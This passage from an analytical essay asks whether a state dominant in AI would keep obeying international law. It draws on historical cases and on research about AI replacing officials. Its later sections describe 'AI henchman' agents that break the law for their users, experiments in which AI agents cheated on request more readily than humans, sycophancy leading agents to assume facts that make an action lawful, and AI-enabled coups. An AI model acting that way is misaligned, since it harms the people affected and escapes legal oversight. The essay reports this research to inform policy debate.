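China dismissed the 2016 ruling much as Rubio dismissed the ICC. It refused to take part in the case and denied that the tribunal had jurisdiction, and a senior Chinese diplomat called the ruling a piece of waste paper. But China said it was defending the law of the sea against a tribunal that had exceeded its powers, not that strong states are above the law.

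China generally presents itself as a defender of the international system with the UN at its core and of an order based on international law. The international rule of law is one of the five principles of the Global Governance Initiative that Xi Jinping launched in September 2025. Chinese diplomats also use this language to criticize Washington, whose phrase "rules-based order" they treat as cover for rules that Americans make themselves. American withdrawals make the Chinese claim more attractive, and Beijing would lose some influence by openly contradicting it.

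The image also suits Chinese interests. Beijing most stresses sovereign equality and non-interference, rules that protect the Communist Party from foreign pressure over its conduct at home. A self-image based on these rules requires little that the Party would not do anyway. It is tested only where China wants something that belongs to someone else. In late 2016 Chinese ships let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal, as the tribunal had in effect required, but this followed a friendly visit to Beijing by the Philippine president. In 2023 the Chinese coast guard was blocking the fishermen with a floating barrier.

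Inside China, nobody can use the image against the leadership the way Crane and Duffy used the American one. The constitution makes the Party's leadership the defining feature of the political system, and the 2023 Foreign Relations Law puts foreign affairs under that leadership. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, told judges to resist the "erroneous" Western idea of judicial independence. Chinese law does bind ordinary officials, and courts apply many treaties in commercial cases. But no court can rule that the Party's leaders have broken the UN Charter, and censors can keep citizens from hearing the accusation.

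The government therefore suffers little at home when its conduct contradicts its words. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the 1984 treaty with Britain on Hong Kong, which promised the city its own way of life for fifty years, was a historical document with no practical significance. China continued to describe itself as a country that honours its treaties.

Party rule could make China's self-image more stable in one respect. China has no elections that might bring in a president who mocks the official story, and officials who have repeated it for decades may come to believe it. A Chinese government that became dominant in AI would probably go on calling itself a defender of international law much longer than an American government led by people like Trump and Rubio. But the Party would decide what the law meant, so foreign governments would learn little from that claim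 about what China would do.

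## What happened where enforcement was absent or withdrawn

Any government can easily call itself law-abiding, so its conduct when nobody can punish it is better evidence of whether it respects the law. Such cases are rare because states can usually put some pressure on one another, but three episodes come fairly close. Until 2002, diplomats at the United Nations could ignore New York's parking rules without penalty. After several post-communist countries joined the European Union in 2004, it could no longer threaten to refuse them membership. And from 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs.

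### Diplomats who could park anywhere

The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects diplomats from prosecution in the country where they serve but obliges them to respect its laws. In New York the authorities could ticket a diplomat's car but could not make the diplomat pay. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million.

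*Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) uses UN diplomats' parking tickets to compare officials from 149 countries who drove on the same streets and faced the same lack of penalties. They differed enormously in how often they parked illegally. Differences in available parking cannot explain much of this variation, because some 87% of the missions were within a mile of the UN complex. Nor can fear of punishment be the only reason to obey, since all the diplomats would then have parked illegally whenever it suited them.

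| Country | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, 1997–2002 | The same, 2002–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Brazil | 30.3 | 0.23 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |

Diplomats from Canada, Japan and the Scandinavian countries left no unpaid tickets. Diplomats from countries that surveys rated as more corrupt generally left more. For missions of the same size, the expected number was about 80% lower for a country with Norway's rating than for one with Nigeria's. The pattern held for tickets issued at night and away from the UN, when few diplomats were likely to be on official business. But the pattern was loose, with a simple correlation of only 0.18 between corruption ratings and tickets per diplomat, and Kuwait, the worst offender, had a fairly good rating.

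The diplomats also appear to have faced little risk of punishment from home, whether from their ministries or through embarrassing press coverage. Fisman and Miguel searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories about the violations, most of them about the problem in general. Diplomats who collected tickets early in their posting did not leave New York any sooner. A former city official who dealt with the missions in the 1980s recalled that they rarely, if ever, punished their staff for parking offences. Countries that received American economic aid had markedly fewer violations, which Fisman and Miguel attributed to goodwill, though it could also have been caution about annoying a donor. Even so, researchers are unlikely to find a case much closer to a complete absence of sanctions.

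Enforcement began in October 2002, when the State Department let the city take the diplomatic plates off cars with three or more unpaid tickets. A new law also allowed the government to deduct the unpaid fines, plus 10%, from a country's foreign aid, though it never did so. The average country's unpaid tickets fell by 98%, from about 196 a year to about 4. Some of the decline had come earlier, after the attacks of September 2001, but the drop in late 2002 was much sharper. In this setting, a modest penalty affected parking violations more than the whole difference in norms between a clean country and a corrupt one.

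The most relevant finding for an AI-dominant state is that diplomats committed more parking violations the longer they stayed in New York. If those from corrupt countries had absorbed American habits, their violations should have fallen. The proportional increase was fastest among diplomats from the least corrupt countries, though from a very low base. Fisman and Miguel conclude that living without enforcement partly eroded the norms these diplomats had brought from home.

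It is unclear how fast the norms eroded. The article reports that violations rose 8.4% with each extra month in New York. At that rate, they would multiply about thirtyfold between a diplomat's sixth month and the end of the fourth year. But the results table measures time on a logarithmic scale, where the same coefficient means an increase of only about 19% over that period. The faster rise among diplomats from clean countries also lost statistical significance when the analysis followed the same individuals over time.

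The rise could also reflect diplomats learning how complete their immunity is. A new arrival may pay tickets out of caution until a colleague explains that nobody has to. Such a diplomat was complying in Koh's narrow sense from the start, to avoid a punishment that turned out not to exist. Both explanations predict more violations with time. But eroding values would weaken a dominant state's obedience over years, whereas officials who were only learning the facts could stop complying as soon as they understood how strong their country had become.

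### New members of the European Union

A country that wants to join the European Union must first incorporate all EU law into its own. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reported regularly on the progress of the post-communist applicants, and a bad report could delay or block their entry. Eight of them joined in 2004, and Bulgaria and Romania followed in 2007. The EU has no procedure for expelling a member, so once a country joined, the EU permanently lost its most powerful threat against it.

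In *After conditionality*, Sedelmeier (2008) found that compliance did not fall once that threat was gone, as it should have if the threat had been the main reason for complying. During the first four years, virtually all the new members complied better than virtually all the old ones. He suggested this was because the years of applying had left them more sensitive to public shaming and with legislative machinery to process EU law.

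Researchers usually measure compliance here by counting *reasoned opinions*, which the Commission issues when it suspects a breach and a first letter to the government has not settled the matter. The Commission can then take the government to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines. The count misses unreported breaches, but it covers every member on the same basis.

Sedelmeier (2009), in *Post-Accession Compliance in the Enlarged European Union*, tested two less flattering explanations for the new members' good record. The first was that they had merely left in place the laws they passed to get in, because repealing them would take effort. If so, they should have done worse on directives with a deadline after they joined, but such directives made up about 48% of the cases against both new and old members. The second was that they feared a special clause in the accession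 treaty, which let the Commission act against serious breaches during the first three years. The eight new members did not start breaking the rules after the clause lapsed in 2007. Reasoned opinions against them fell by about a fifth, though their lead shrank somewhat because those against older members fell by about two-fifths. Poland was the main exception among the eight, with an increase of 38%.

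The eastern countries kept up their record of compliance for a decade. *Larger and more law abiding?* (Börzel and Sedelmeier 2017) compares each wave of new members with the states already inside. Greece, Portugal and Spain joined in the 1980s without this kind of supervised preparation, and by their sixth year they had more than twice as many reasoned opinions as the older members. The eastern countries were also poor and had weak administrations, but they stayed below the older members' level. Supervised preparation appeared to improve later compliance in some versions of the statistical analysis, but not all.

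Critics suspected decoupling, meaning that the eastern members adopted laws but did not apply them in practice. One group of researchers who studied social policy in several of these states described a "world of dead letters". Later work covering 24 directives in four policy areas found that the gap between law and practice was no wider in the east than in the west, except in social policy. Decoupling therefore explains some of the good record, but probably not most of it.

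Having staff who knew how to turn a directive into a statute seems to have mattered more for compliance than affection for the EU or long practice in obeying it. Börzel and Sedelmeier found that public support for membership was not associated with better compliance, and in several versions of their analysis it was associated with worse. Eurosceptic Britain and Denmark had good records. Three of the founding members had consistently bad records after half a century of membership, which counts against the idea that obedience becomes a habit with time.

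### The incentives that stayed

The new members still faced outside pressure to obey. The Court of Justice could fine them, the Commission watched them, and they depended on the EU for money and trade. In *Why No Backsliding?* (2010), Levitz and Pop-Eleches tried to measure how much these ties contributed. They followed democracy and the quality of government in 28 post-communist countries from 1990 to 2007. Reform slowed in the new members after they joined, particularly on corruption, but did not reverse. Levitz and Pop-Eleches called this "coasting along".

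Countries that received more EU aid made more progress in democracy and government effectiveness. Taking aid into account reduced the apparent effect of being a candidate by 20% to 25%, so aid explains some, but not most, of the candidates' good performance. Trade with the EU, foreign travel and migration to western Europe were also associated with progress on democracy and corruption. Officials told the two researchers about peer pressure in Brussels, where nobody wanted to represent the country that was furthest behind.

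Foreign travel and work may have changed citizens as well as governments. In a 2008 survey of 1,200 Bulgarians, those with more experience of the West were no more likely than others to think their officials corrupt, but they were more dissatisfied with the government's response to corruption and more likely to protest or contact a politician. This internal pressure began abroad, and it could last in a state that no longer feared its neighbours, as long as its citizens kept travelling.

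The study ended only three years after the first countries joined, and its optimism about corruption looks premature. *Preventing Backsliding in Post-Communist Europe* (Kartal, 2016) used figures up to 2012 for 27 post-communist countries and reported substantial reversals in the control of corruption in the vast majority of the new members. EU law contains little on domestic corruption, so the Commission could seldom take anyone to court over it.

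Older members faced the same Court and the same fines, so these sanctions alone cannot explain why the newcomers did better. But the newcomers received far more EU money relative to the size of their economies, and they had more to lose from a bad reputation. Internal institutions probably made compliance easy, while the remaining incentives gave governments a reason not to interfere with them. The next few years tested this arrangement in two countries whose governments wanted to rule without independent courts.

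### Hungary and Poland

Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, six years after the country joined the EU. His government lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which removed much of the senior judiciary at once. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that this was unlawful age discrimination. Hungary changed the rule, but by then it had filled the vacancies, and few of the senior judges got their old posts back.

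Poland's crisis began in late 2015. Szczerbiak (2026), in *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?*, traces it to the outgoing centrist government, which in its last weeks rushed through five appointments to the tribunal that reviews Polish laws. The right-wing Law and Justice party then won the election and appointed five judges of its own. The tribunal ruled that three of the earlier appointments were valid, but the new government refused to accept the ruling. Sierakowski (2026), in *Poland's Constitutional Civil War*, recalls that the government also declined to publish some of the tribunal's judgments. The EU's Court of Justice and the Venice Commission, a European body of constitutional experts, both objected.

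During these years both governments largely kept applying ordinary EU law on matters such as product standards and the environment, although Poland's record was poor. Börzel and Sedelmeier explain the contrast by the different sanctions. EU members promise to respect democracy and the rule of law, but suspending a member's rights for breaking that promise requires all the others to agree, so Hungary and Poland could protect each other. A working court enforced ordinary law, and following it preserved the benefits of membership.

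This comparison is useful because the same governments faced strong sanctions for breaking some rules and weak sanctions for breaking others, and they broke the ones with weak sanctions. But they also had more to gain from breaking those rules, since controlling the judges helps a prime minister stay in power far more than breaking a directive on animal welfare does. Either the weaker sanctions or the larger gain could explain the pattern.

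In both countries, the change came when an election brought in leaders who wanted something the rules forbade and had the votes to get it, whereas the diplomats had changed gradually. Most of the other new members kept similar promises under the same weak sanctions, so the end of the membership threat gave governments an opportunity to break their promises that only some took.

Internal resistance was strongest among Polish judges. Some sent questions about the reforms to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, whose rulings they could then rely on at home. The government disciplined several judges who did not comply. In October 2021 the Court of Justice fined Poland €1 million a day for keeping a disciplinary body that it had ordered Poland to suspend. Poland abolished the body the following year. Judges in an AI-dominant state might be equally brave, but no foreign court would be able to fine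 their government.

The EU eventually sanctioned Hungary as well. In 2022 it froze 55% of the funds committed to three development programmes, citing corruption and weak prosecution, according to Xinhua's *EU Commission proposes unlocking 4.2 billion euros in frozen funds for Hungary* (2026). Orbán stayed in office for more than three years afterwards, until voters removed him in April 2026. His successor, Péter Magyar, made recovering the money a priority. The EU lifted the measures in October after his government adopted anti-corruption reforms, which released €4.2 billion (Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026)). Freund (2026), a German member of the European Parliament, adds in *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden* that the Commission was still reviewing more than €10 billion in other aid, and that nobody yet knew whether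 the new laws would work in practice.

Hungary's recovery therefore had a domestic cause, the election, and an external one, the frozen funds. The two are hard to separate because the freeze gave the opposition an argument. In Poland a change of government was not enough. Law and Justice lost power in 2023, but its allies kept the presidency, and on 1 December 2026 the president vetoed a bill on the status of the disputed judges (Notes from Poland's *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges* (2026)). Szczerbiak warns of a lasting "legal dualism", in which people accept or reject a court's authority according to their party. Both Polish camps say they are defending the constitution, so an attachment to legality no longer settles what the government should do.

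### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and used two against Japan the following month. The Soviet Union did not test one until 29 August 1949. Only the United States had atomic bombs during those four years, which makes that period the nearest precedent for a decisive lead in technology. The most extreme use of the lead would have been a *preventive war*, an attack on the Soviet Union before it could build its own bombs. The new United Nations Charter prohibited such an attack.

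Some officials favoured preventive war or came close to it. Early in 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the project to build the atomic bomb, wrote that a realistic America would destroy the nuclear facilities of any country it did not fully trust. He complained that Americans appeared to be idealists instead. The historian Gentile finds that thinking about preventive war became widespread and influenced postwar planning, although its supporters were often cryptic because it violated a powerful American ideal of never striking first.

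The most open calls for preventive war came after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. In August 1950, during the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews called for Americans to consider starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. Major General Orvil Anderson, who headed the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week if ordered to. He thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilization. The White House disowned Matthews's speech, and the Air Force suspended Anderson. Truman told the country on 1 September that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators". Time's *Background For War* reported that the president had "effectively, and prudently" muffled official discussion of the subject.

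Truman's private remarks suggest that he meant it. The day after the attack on Nagasaki, he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his approval, and he told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In July 1948, when defence officials wanted the military to take custody of the bombs, he refused, telling them that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon because it killed women and children. The government still had no policy then on who could order an atomic attack or when, according to a book extract about Truman published by CrimeReads.

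But Truman's restraint had limits. Japan was already offering to surrender when he stopped the bombing, and the next bomb would not be ready for about a week. A few days later, with the surrender still not settled, he talked of bombing Tokyo. In September 1948 he told his defence secretary that he prayed he would never have to make such a decision again, but that he would if necessary. American war plans relied on atomic attacks on Soviet cities from the start of any war. Truman's scruples about how to fight a war were much weaker than his scruples about starting one.

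Material limits could explain the restraint even if conscience played no part. The United States had nine atomic bombs in the middle of 1946, thirteen a year later and about fifty in 1948. It kept them in pieces, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Only about thirty bombers could carry them. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes the United States as the undisputed world power of the period, with Europe in ruins, but questions how real its atomic monopoly was.

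The Soviet army could also retaliate without atomic bombs, by occupying western Europe. The United States had cut its forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million by 1947, and few voters wanted to call them up again for another world war. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to seriously reduce its army's ability to overrun western Europe. Even a leader with no moral objection to a war could have read that report and decided against one.

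For most of the nuclear monopoly, then, we can learn little about the strength of American scruples from American conduct. Scruples have to restrain a state on their own only when breaking the law has no external consequences, and in the 1940s those consequences would have been heavy and the gain doubtful. Officials' secret writing is better evidence, since they had no audience to impress. In April 1950 NSC-68, a classified review of American strategy drafted mainly by the State Department's Paul Nitze, rejected preventive war on both practical and moral grounds. It warned that an attack would probably not force a surrender, that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, and that responsibility for one would be "morally corrosive".

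The two kinds of argument are hard to separate even in Nitze's papers. That November he considered using the bomb in Korea. He thought a strike on purely military targets would kill few civilians and might work, but he advised against it. According to *Containing the Atom*, his reason was that using the bomb would have "world-wide repercussions" and could leave the United States in "a disadvantageous moral position". He used moral language, but his worry was partly about how allies in the UN force would react, which is an external sanction.

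Moral restraint probably had some effect. It kept preventive war out of respectable discussion, so its supporters had to hint at it, and it gave Truman a ready reason to silence them. Without it, officials might have planned for such a war more seriously and built the bombs for it sooner. No good evidence shows that it would have prevented an attack if victory had been certain and losses low. The surveys in which about half of Americans accepted a nuclear strike to save their own soldiers give some reason for doubt. The officials on record seldom mentioned the UN Charter. They spoke of tradition, conscience and Pearl Harbor, so their image of the United States as a country that does not attack first restrained them, and a habit of obeying international law did so only indirectly.

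### How far the cases carry over

| | Parking in New York | EU accession | Nuclear monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who faced the choice | Individual diplomats | Governments, ministries and courts | A president and a few advisers |
| Outside costs that remained | Almost none | Fines, frozen funds, lost standing | Soviet occupation of western Europe, lost allies |
| Length | Five years of records | More than twenty years so far | Four years |
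| What was at stake | A convenient space and a fine of about $55 | Small for most directives, a government's hold on power for the courts | Millions of lives and the balance of power |

No state in these cases had both a great deal to gain from a breach and nothing to fear from anyone. Sanctions were most completely absent where the stakes were lowest. The cases are therefore limited evidence about an AI-dominant state, which could face high stakes and no sanctions at the same time.

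The diplomats had reason to expect their immunity to last, as the leaders of a dominant state would, so their behaviour is a fair guide to how such a state would treat routine obligations that individual officials carry out, such as consular notices or fishing quotas. States that began with strong legal cultures would probably keep most of these obligations at first, and others might drop them quickly. But the diplomats had grown up in countries that enforced parking rules, and missions regularly replaced them with newcomers from the same countries. An AI-dominant state could not bring in officials whom others had taught to obey. It would have to keep teaching its own, through its courts and law schools, or expect compliance to decline slowly, as it did in New York.

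EU accession is the closest of these cases to that of a dominant state because it tested whole governments. Once a country joined, the EU also permanently lost the ability to threaten it with exclusion from membership. But each new member was still much weaker than the union, so the case shows what well-built legal institutions can do with some outside support and leaves open what they could do with none. Hungary and Poland also suggest that a dominant state's ministries might apply thousands of technical rules correctly for decades while its leaders broke the few that limited their own power.

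The nuclear monopoly comes closest to AI dominance in its stakes and the size of the lead, but American officials knew it would end. In 1948, the Central Intelligence Agency's best guess was that the Soviet Union would have a bomb by mid-1953. The argument for preventive war depended on that deadline, since an attack made sense only if the chance was about to disappear. A state that expected to stay ahead would have less reason to attack in a hurry, but also less reason to be careful. Truman's advisers had to consider living for decades beside a Soviet Union that had its own bombs and remembered what the United States had done, whereas leaders who expected permanent dominance could ignore that prospect.

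Lasting dominance would also let a state take what it wanted in small steps, by rewriting a trade agreement one year and ignoring a maritime boundary the next. None of these steps would look like striking first, so its leaders might never feel the scruple that restrained Truman.

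## Legal habits when AI systems do officials' work

A state can pass on its legal habits by training new officials, but only while officials do the work. The Chayeses found these habits in treaty offices, Koh in agency lawyers and standard procedures, and Goodman and Jinks in individuals who want to fit in with their peers. If AI systems draft options, check plans and carry out orders, the people with these habits will have less say in what the state does, and some will lose their jobs.

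An AI-dominant state would probably automate its own government earlier and more thoroughly than other states. It could replace cautious officials with systems that do whatever its leaders ask, or it could build legal rules into the systems more firmly than legal training instills them in people.

### Institutional atrophy

Toni Erskine, a scholar of international politics, and the sociologist Jenny Davis argue that AI could make states worse at *institutional learning*. A state learns in this sense when it examines what it did and then changes its rules, procedures or culture, so that later decisions differ even after the people involved have left. Their example is the British inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the government announced in 2009 after wide condemnation of the war. Its chairman, John Chilcot, reported in 2016 that military action had not yet been a last resort and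 that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat. Officials then reviewed how information and advice reached ministers.

Erskine and Davis think that states absorb international rules on the use of force through this kind of learning. It doesn't guarantee obedience, since a state can examine its conduct and decide that it was right, but they consider it necessary. They call the gradual loss of the ability to learn in this way *institutional atrophy* and describe four ways in which AI could cause it.

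- **Disrupted deliberation.** When a government reorganizes its decisions around AI tools, information takes new routes and old chains of command break. The reviews that went with the old structure disappear too, at least until somebody builds new ones.
- **Obscured decisions.** An inquiry can find out what a system recommended but often not why, so it cannot tell which part of the process to reform.
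- **Institutional automation bias.** People tend to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. An organization can build this tendency into its procedures by cutting the time for checks, until staff regard the checks as pointless and abolish them.
- **Magnified conservatism.** Organizations already resist change. Systems trained on past data add to the resistance, because they interpret new situations through old patterns and may never suggest a course that has no precedent.

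Erskine and Davis offer this conceptual argument as a provocation for others to test, and they don't measure the decline in any state. The argument also concerns only decision-support tools, which inform leaders who still make the final choice about war. Between 2019 and 2021, an American special forces unit and its contractors used an early tool of this kind, Raven Sentry, to predict insurgent attacks in Afghanistan, reportedly with 70% accuracy.

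Automation bias seems the most plausible of the four causes, because it requires no bad intentions. A military lawyer who once had an afternoon to study a proposed strike might get ten minutes to approve an AI system's legal assessment of it. It is less clear that AI would obscure how decisions are made. Inquiries into human decisions depend on fading memories and self-serving testimony. If a government kept the AI model and the information it received, investigators could change one fact, run the model again and see whether its advice changed, which the Chilcot inquiry could not do with Tony Blair. But the government would have to be willing to keep the records and hand them over.

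Erskine and Miller (2026) describe a related effect on leaders in *Computer says, “war”*. Language models imitate deliberation so well that leaders may treat an output as a reasoned judgement and feel less responsible for acting on it. Conscience would then do less to restrain them from breaching international law, even though nobody had decided to weaken that restraint.

### Could conservative machines preserve old rules?

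Erskine and Davis treat magnified conservatism as a danger, though they grant that resistance to change makes an organization stable. In a newly dominant state, that stability might protect international law. The state's AI systems would have learned from a long record of states mostly respecting borders, embassies and prisoners. They might keep treating such restraint as normal even after the state no longer feared punishment, much as people in Hopf's account follow a habit without reconsidering it.

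One experiment gives this idea a little support. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, followed precedent closely and was little influenced by how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Law students had done the same, but professional judges had not.

However, the historical record contains breaches. A system that predicts what powerful states will do could learn that they often exempt themselves from inconvenient rules, and could advise a dominant state accordingly. The argument also fits language models less well than Raven Sentry, which could only extend patterns in its data. A language model can defend a policy that no state has ever tried, if its user asks for one. Nor would a system have learned rules that states agreed on after its training, which could include most rules about AI.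 The conservatism of AI systems would therefore help most with long-established rules on familiar matters, where human habits were already strongest.

### The double black box

*The Double Black Box*, a 2025 book by the American law professor Ashley Deeks, examines how AI affects the people who are supposed to keep secret operations lawful. The outer box in the title is the secrecy around national security, and the inner box is an AI system whose workings even its users cannot fully explain.

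A government lawyer can ask a human planner for reasons, but it is harder to find out what factors affected an algorithm's output or what data its developers trained it on, especially if a contractor built it. The lawyer may therefore be unable to tell whether the government obtained the data legally. Some statutes and treaties also assume that a person will make a particular judgement, so it may be unclear whether the government can legally use AI to make it. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from the book, recalls that American intelligence officials once misunderstood how a surveillance programme worked and misinformed the court that supervised it. That programme did not use AI, but Deeks expects such errors to become common when agencies add neural networks.

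Deeks also expects power to move from lawyers and policymakers to engineers, who decide which outcomes a system prioritizes and may have no legal training. This would weaken bureaucratic legalism even if the government kept all its lawyers. Engineers can acquire legal habits, and Deeks wants lawyers to work alongside them as they design and test the systems. But software engineers, unlike lawyers, generally don't need a professional licence, so they can't be stripped of one for building a system that ignores the Geneva Conventions.

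Congress would have similar trouble. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) notes that legislators may not know whether AI contributed to an incident, and so which incidents to investigate. Deeks proposes a statute modelled on the rules for covert action, with reports to Congress on high-risk systems. Patel thinks this would be an improvement but sees a practical difficulty, because a covert operation is a distinct event that the president can report, whereas a system that supports battlefield command may run continuously.

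At a lecture in March 2026, Deeks was sceptical of international limits on national security AI because they would be hard to enforce, and expected more from domestic procedures. Handrinos (2026), in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, reports that Deeks also counted foreign allies among the outsiders who can sometimes learn about secret activities and put pressure on the government. Allies of a dominant state might still learn something, but they would have little leverage. Most of the oversight would fall to Congress, the courts and the government's own lawyers, whose job the double black box makes harder.

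### Leaders who need fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a more drastic change in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. Seizing a country has always required the cooperation of many soldiers, police officers and civil servants, who can stop the attempt by refusing. AI systems that could do their work would remove this obstacle. Davidson and colleagues worry about systems loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and small groups with sole access to the most powerful capabilities.

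Their subject is the seizure of power at home, but breaking international law also requires many people's cooperation. Alberto Mora's opposition to harsh interrogation and the Coast Guard's change of plan over the Haitian boat both depended on somebody speaking up. If an AI system had planned and carried out either operation, there might have been nobody to do so.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *AI henchman* for an agent that serves its user loyally and breaks the law whenever that helps the user. Such an agent cannot go to prison or lose a pension, so its only reason to obey the law is to keep its user out of trouble. In one of the paper's examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden for violating the Constitution. If an AI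 system ran the prison and did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the relevant statute applies only to persons and the state may be immune.

International law raises the same problem. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that an AI agent would not leak news of a breach to the press or fear arrest while travelling abroad. It also cites experiments in which people got AI agents to cheat without telling them exactly what to do. The AI agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did. A minister could therefore give an AI system a target, leave the method open and avoid knowing how the system met it.

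Replacing varied people with copies of one system also reduces the chance that anyone objects. Suppose twenty officials handle an unlawful plan and each independently has a 10% chance of objecting. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Twenty copies of the same model would tend to react alike, so if the model has a 10% chance of objecting, the chance that any copy objects could stay close to 10%. Real officials influence one another, and one objection may achieve nothing, but a varied staff is still more likely to include someone like Mora.

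Legal norms also disappear more slowly from a staff of people. If everyone in a ministry holds a norm, a tenth of the staff leave each year, and none of their replacements hold it, the share who hold it after *n* years is 0.9ⁿ, which falls to half in six to seven years. The decline is slower if the remaining staff can teach the norm to recruits. In the last column of the table, a recruit's chance of learning it is half the share of the staff who still hold it, so that share falls by 5% a year and takes more than thirteen years to halve.

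| Years | Share holding the norm if no recruits learn it | Share holding the norm if some recruits learn it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 77% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% |

A leader who wants to change officials' legal habits quickly has to dismiss people, as the Trump administration did in 2025, and dismissals attract headlines and lawsuits. If AI systems did the officials' work, a software update could remove the habit of obeying international law from every copy of a system overnight without anybody outside the government noticing. A new government could restore the habit just as quickly, without spending years rebuilding a demoralized staff. Legal habits would therefore depend much more on who held office at the time.

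No government can yet run entirely on AI, and one that tried would still depend on the engineers and companies that build and maintain its systems. They would be far fewer than the officials AI replaced, but some might refuse to help.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

O'Keefe and colleagues want governments to use *law-following AI* instead of AI henchmen. Both serve their users, but a law-following agent refuses to break the law for them. Older proposals for law-abiding machines required programmers to translate each rule into code. Current AI systems can read statutes and court judgments directly, so O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving them a general disposition to follow the law rather than a fixed list of commands.

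O'Keefe and colleagues explain the difference between a henchman and a law-following agent with an old distinction in legal theory. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes imagined a "bad man" who cares about the law only because of what will happen to him if he breaks it. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart described an "internal point of view", from which people treat a rule as a standard for their conduct. In Koh's terms, the henchman complies and the law-following agent behaves as if it obeys. A henchman working for an AI-dominant state would face few consequences from abroad and would break international law much more often, while a law-following agent would behave as before. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a machine can really accept a rule, since their proposal requires only that it behave as if it does.

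Supporters of law-following AI care most that agents obey the core of constitutional and criminal law and basic tort law. They do not ask for perfect obedience to every law, and they think an agent might sometimes take an action that could turn out to be illegal. Their case is strongest for government, where they would require proof that an agent follows the law before anyone deploys it. They also suggest computer chips that run only certified agents. Supporters are still tentative about the technology, which O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) call "plausibly desirable" in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

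*Treaty-Following AI* applies the idea to agreements between states. The parties would choose a treaty, and each would design its government's AI agents to refuse any action that breaches it. The treaty would act as a technical limit on what the agent does, and the agent itself would have no duties under international law. In one simple version, the agent would go through these steps before it accepted a goal or took an action:

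1. It looks for conflicts between the treaty and its goal, or between the treaty and the steps it plans to take.
2. It finds the relevant provision and works out the plausible readings.
3. If the text is unclear, it may consult other international rules or the decisions of a tribunal that the treaty names.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to breach the treaty and compares this with a permitted level of legal risk.
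5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and can suggest another way to reach the goal.

Suppose a treaty bans cyberattacks on civilian power supplies, and an intelligence agency tells its AI agent to cut the electricity to a military radar. The radar shares a power line with a hospital, and the agent puts the chance of a breach at 30%. If the agent may accept at most a 10% risk, it refuses and proposes attacking the radar's software instead. A human official might have gone ahead, especially with a reassuring legal opinion to cite. The permitted level of risk therefore matters as much as the wording of the treaty, and a state could weaken the agent's restraint by raising that level without changing the text.

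A full legal analysis of every small step an AI agent takes would be slow and expensive. The agent could use rules of thumb for ordinary tasks and save the full procedure for doubtful ones, as people consult a lawyer only when they are unsure. Agents can also read long texts quickly, so negotiators could write rules for a particular military base or undersea cable. More detail could reduce the ambiguity that the Chayeses blamed for many breaches, but it would also create more opportunities for provisions to conflict.

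### Whose interpretation the agent follows

Most disputed government acts have some legal argument behind them, so an agent that follows the law needs a way to choose between readings. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting it rely on its own judgement, but they worry that it might reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide, ignoring improper influences on the result such as a bribed judge or a presidential pardon. But many rules that bind the executive branch, including much of the law on the use of force, never reach a court, so such predictions are of little use for those rules.

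O'Keefe and colleagues also ask, without answering, whether Congress could require the government's AI agents to reject the president's reading of the law, which usually comes from the Office of Legal Counsel. The answer could decide whether the idea works. An agent that accepted the office's opinions would not have refused to take part in waterboarding or the strikes on suspected drug boats, but one that rejected them would give its designers, or whichever court it followed, a veto over an elected president.

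Following the courts has risks, because one judge's ruling could change the conduct of every AI agent in the government at once. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest that a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country should hear such disputes first.

States that sign a treaty for AI agents could agree on special rules of interpretation or create a tribunal to settle disagreements. A dominant state would have considerable bargaining power over those rules and could refuse to renew the judges' terms. If each state's agents interpreted the treaty themselves, they might favour their own governments. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that common training methods reward a model for telling users what they want to hear, which could lead an agent to assume unlikely facts because those facts would make an action lawful.

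### Why a dominant state would install or keep the limit

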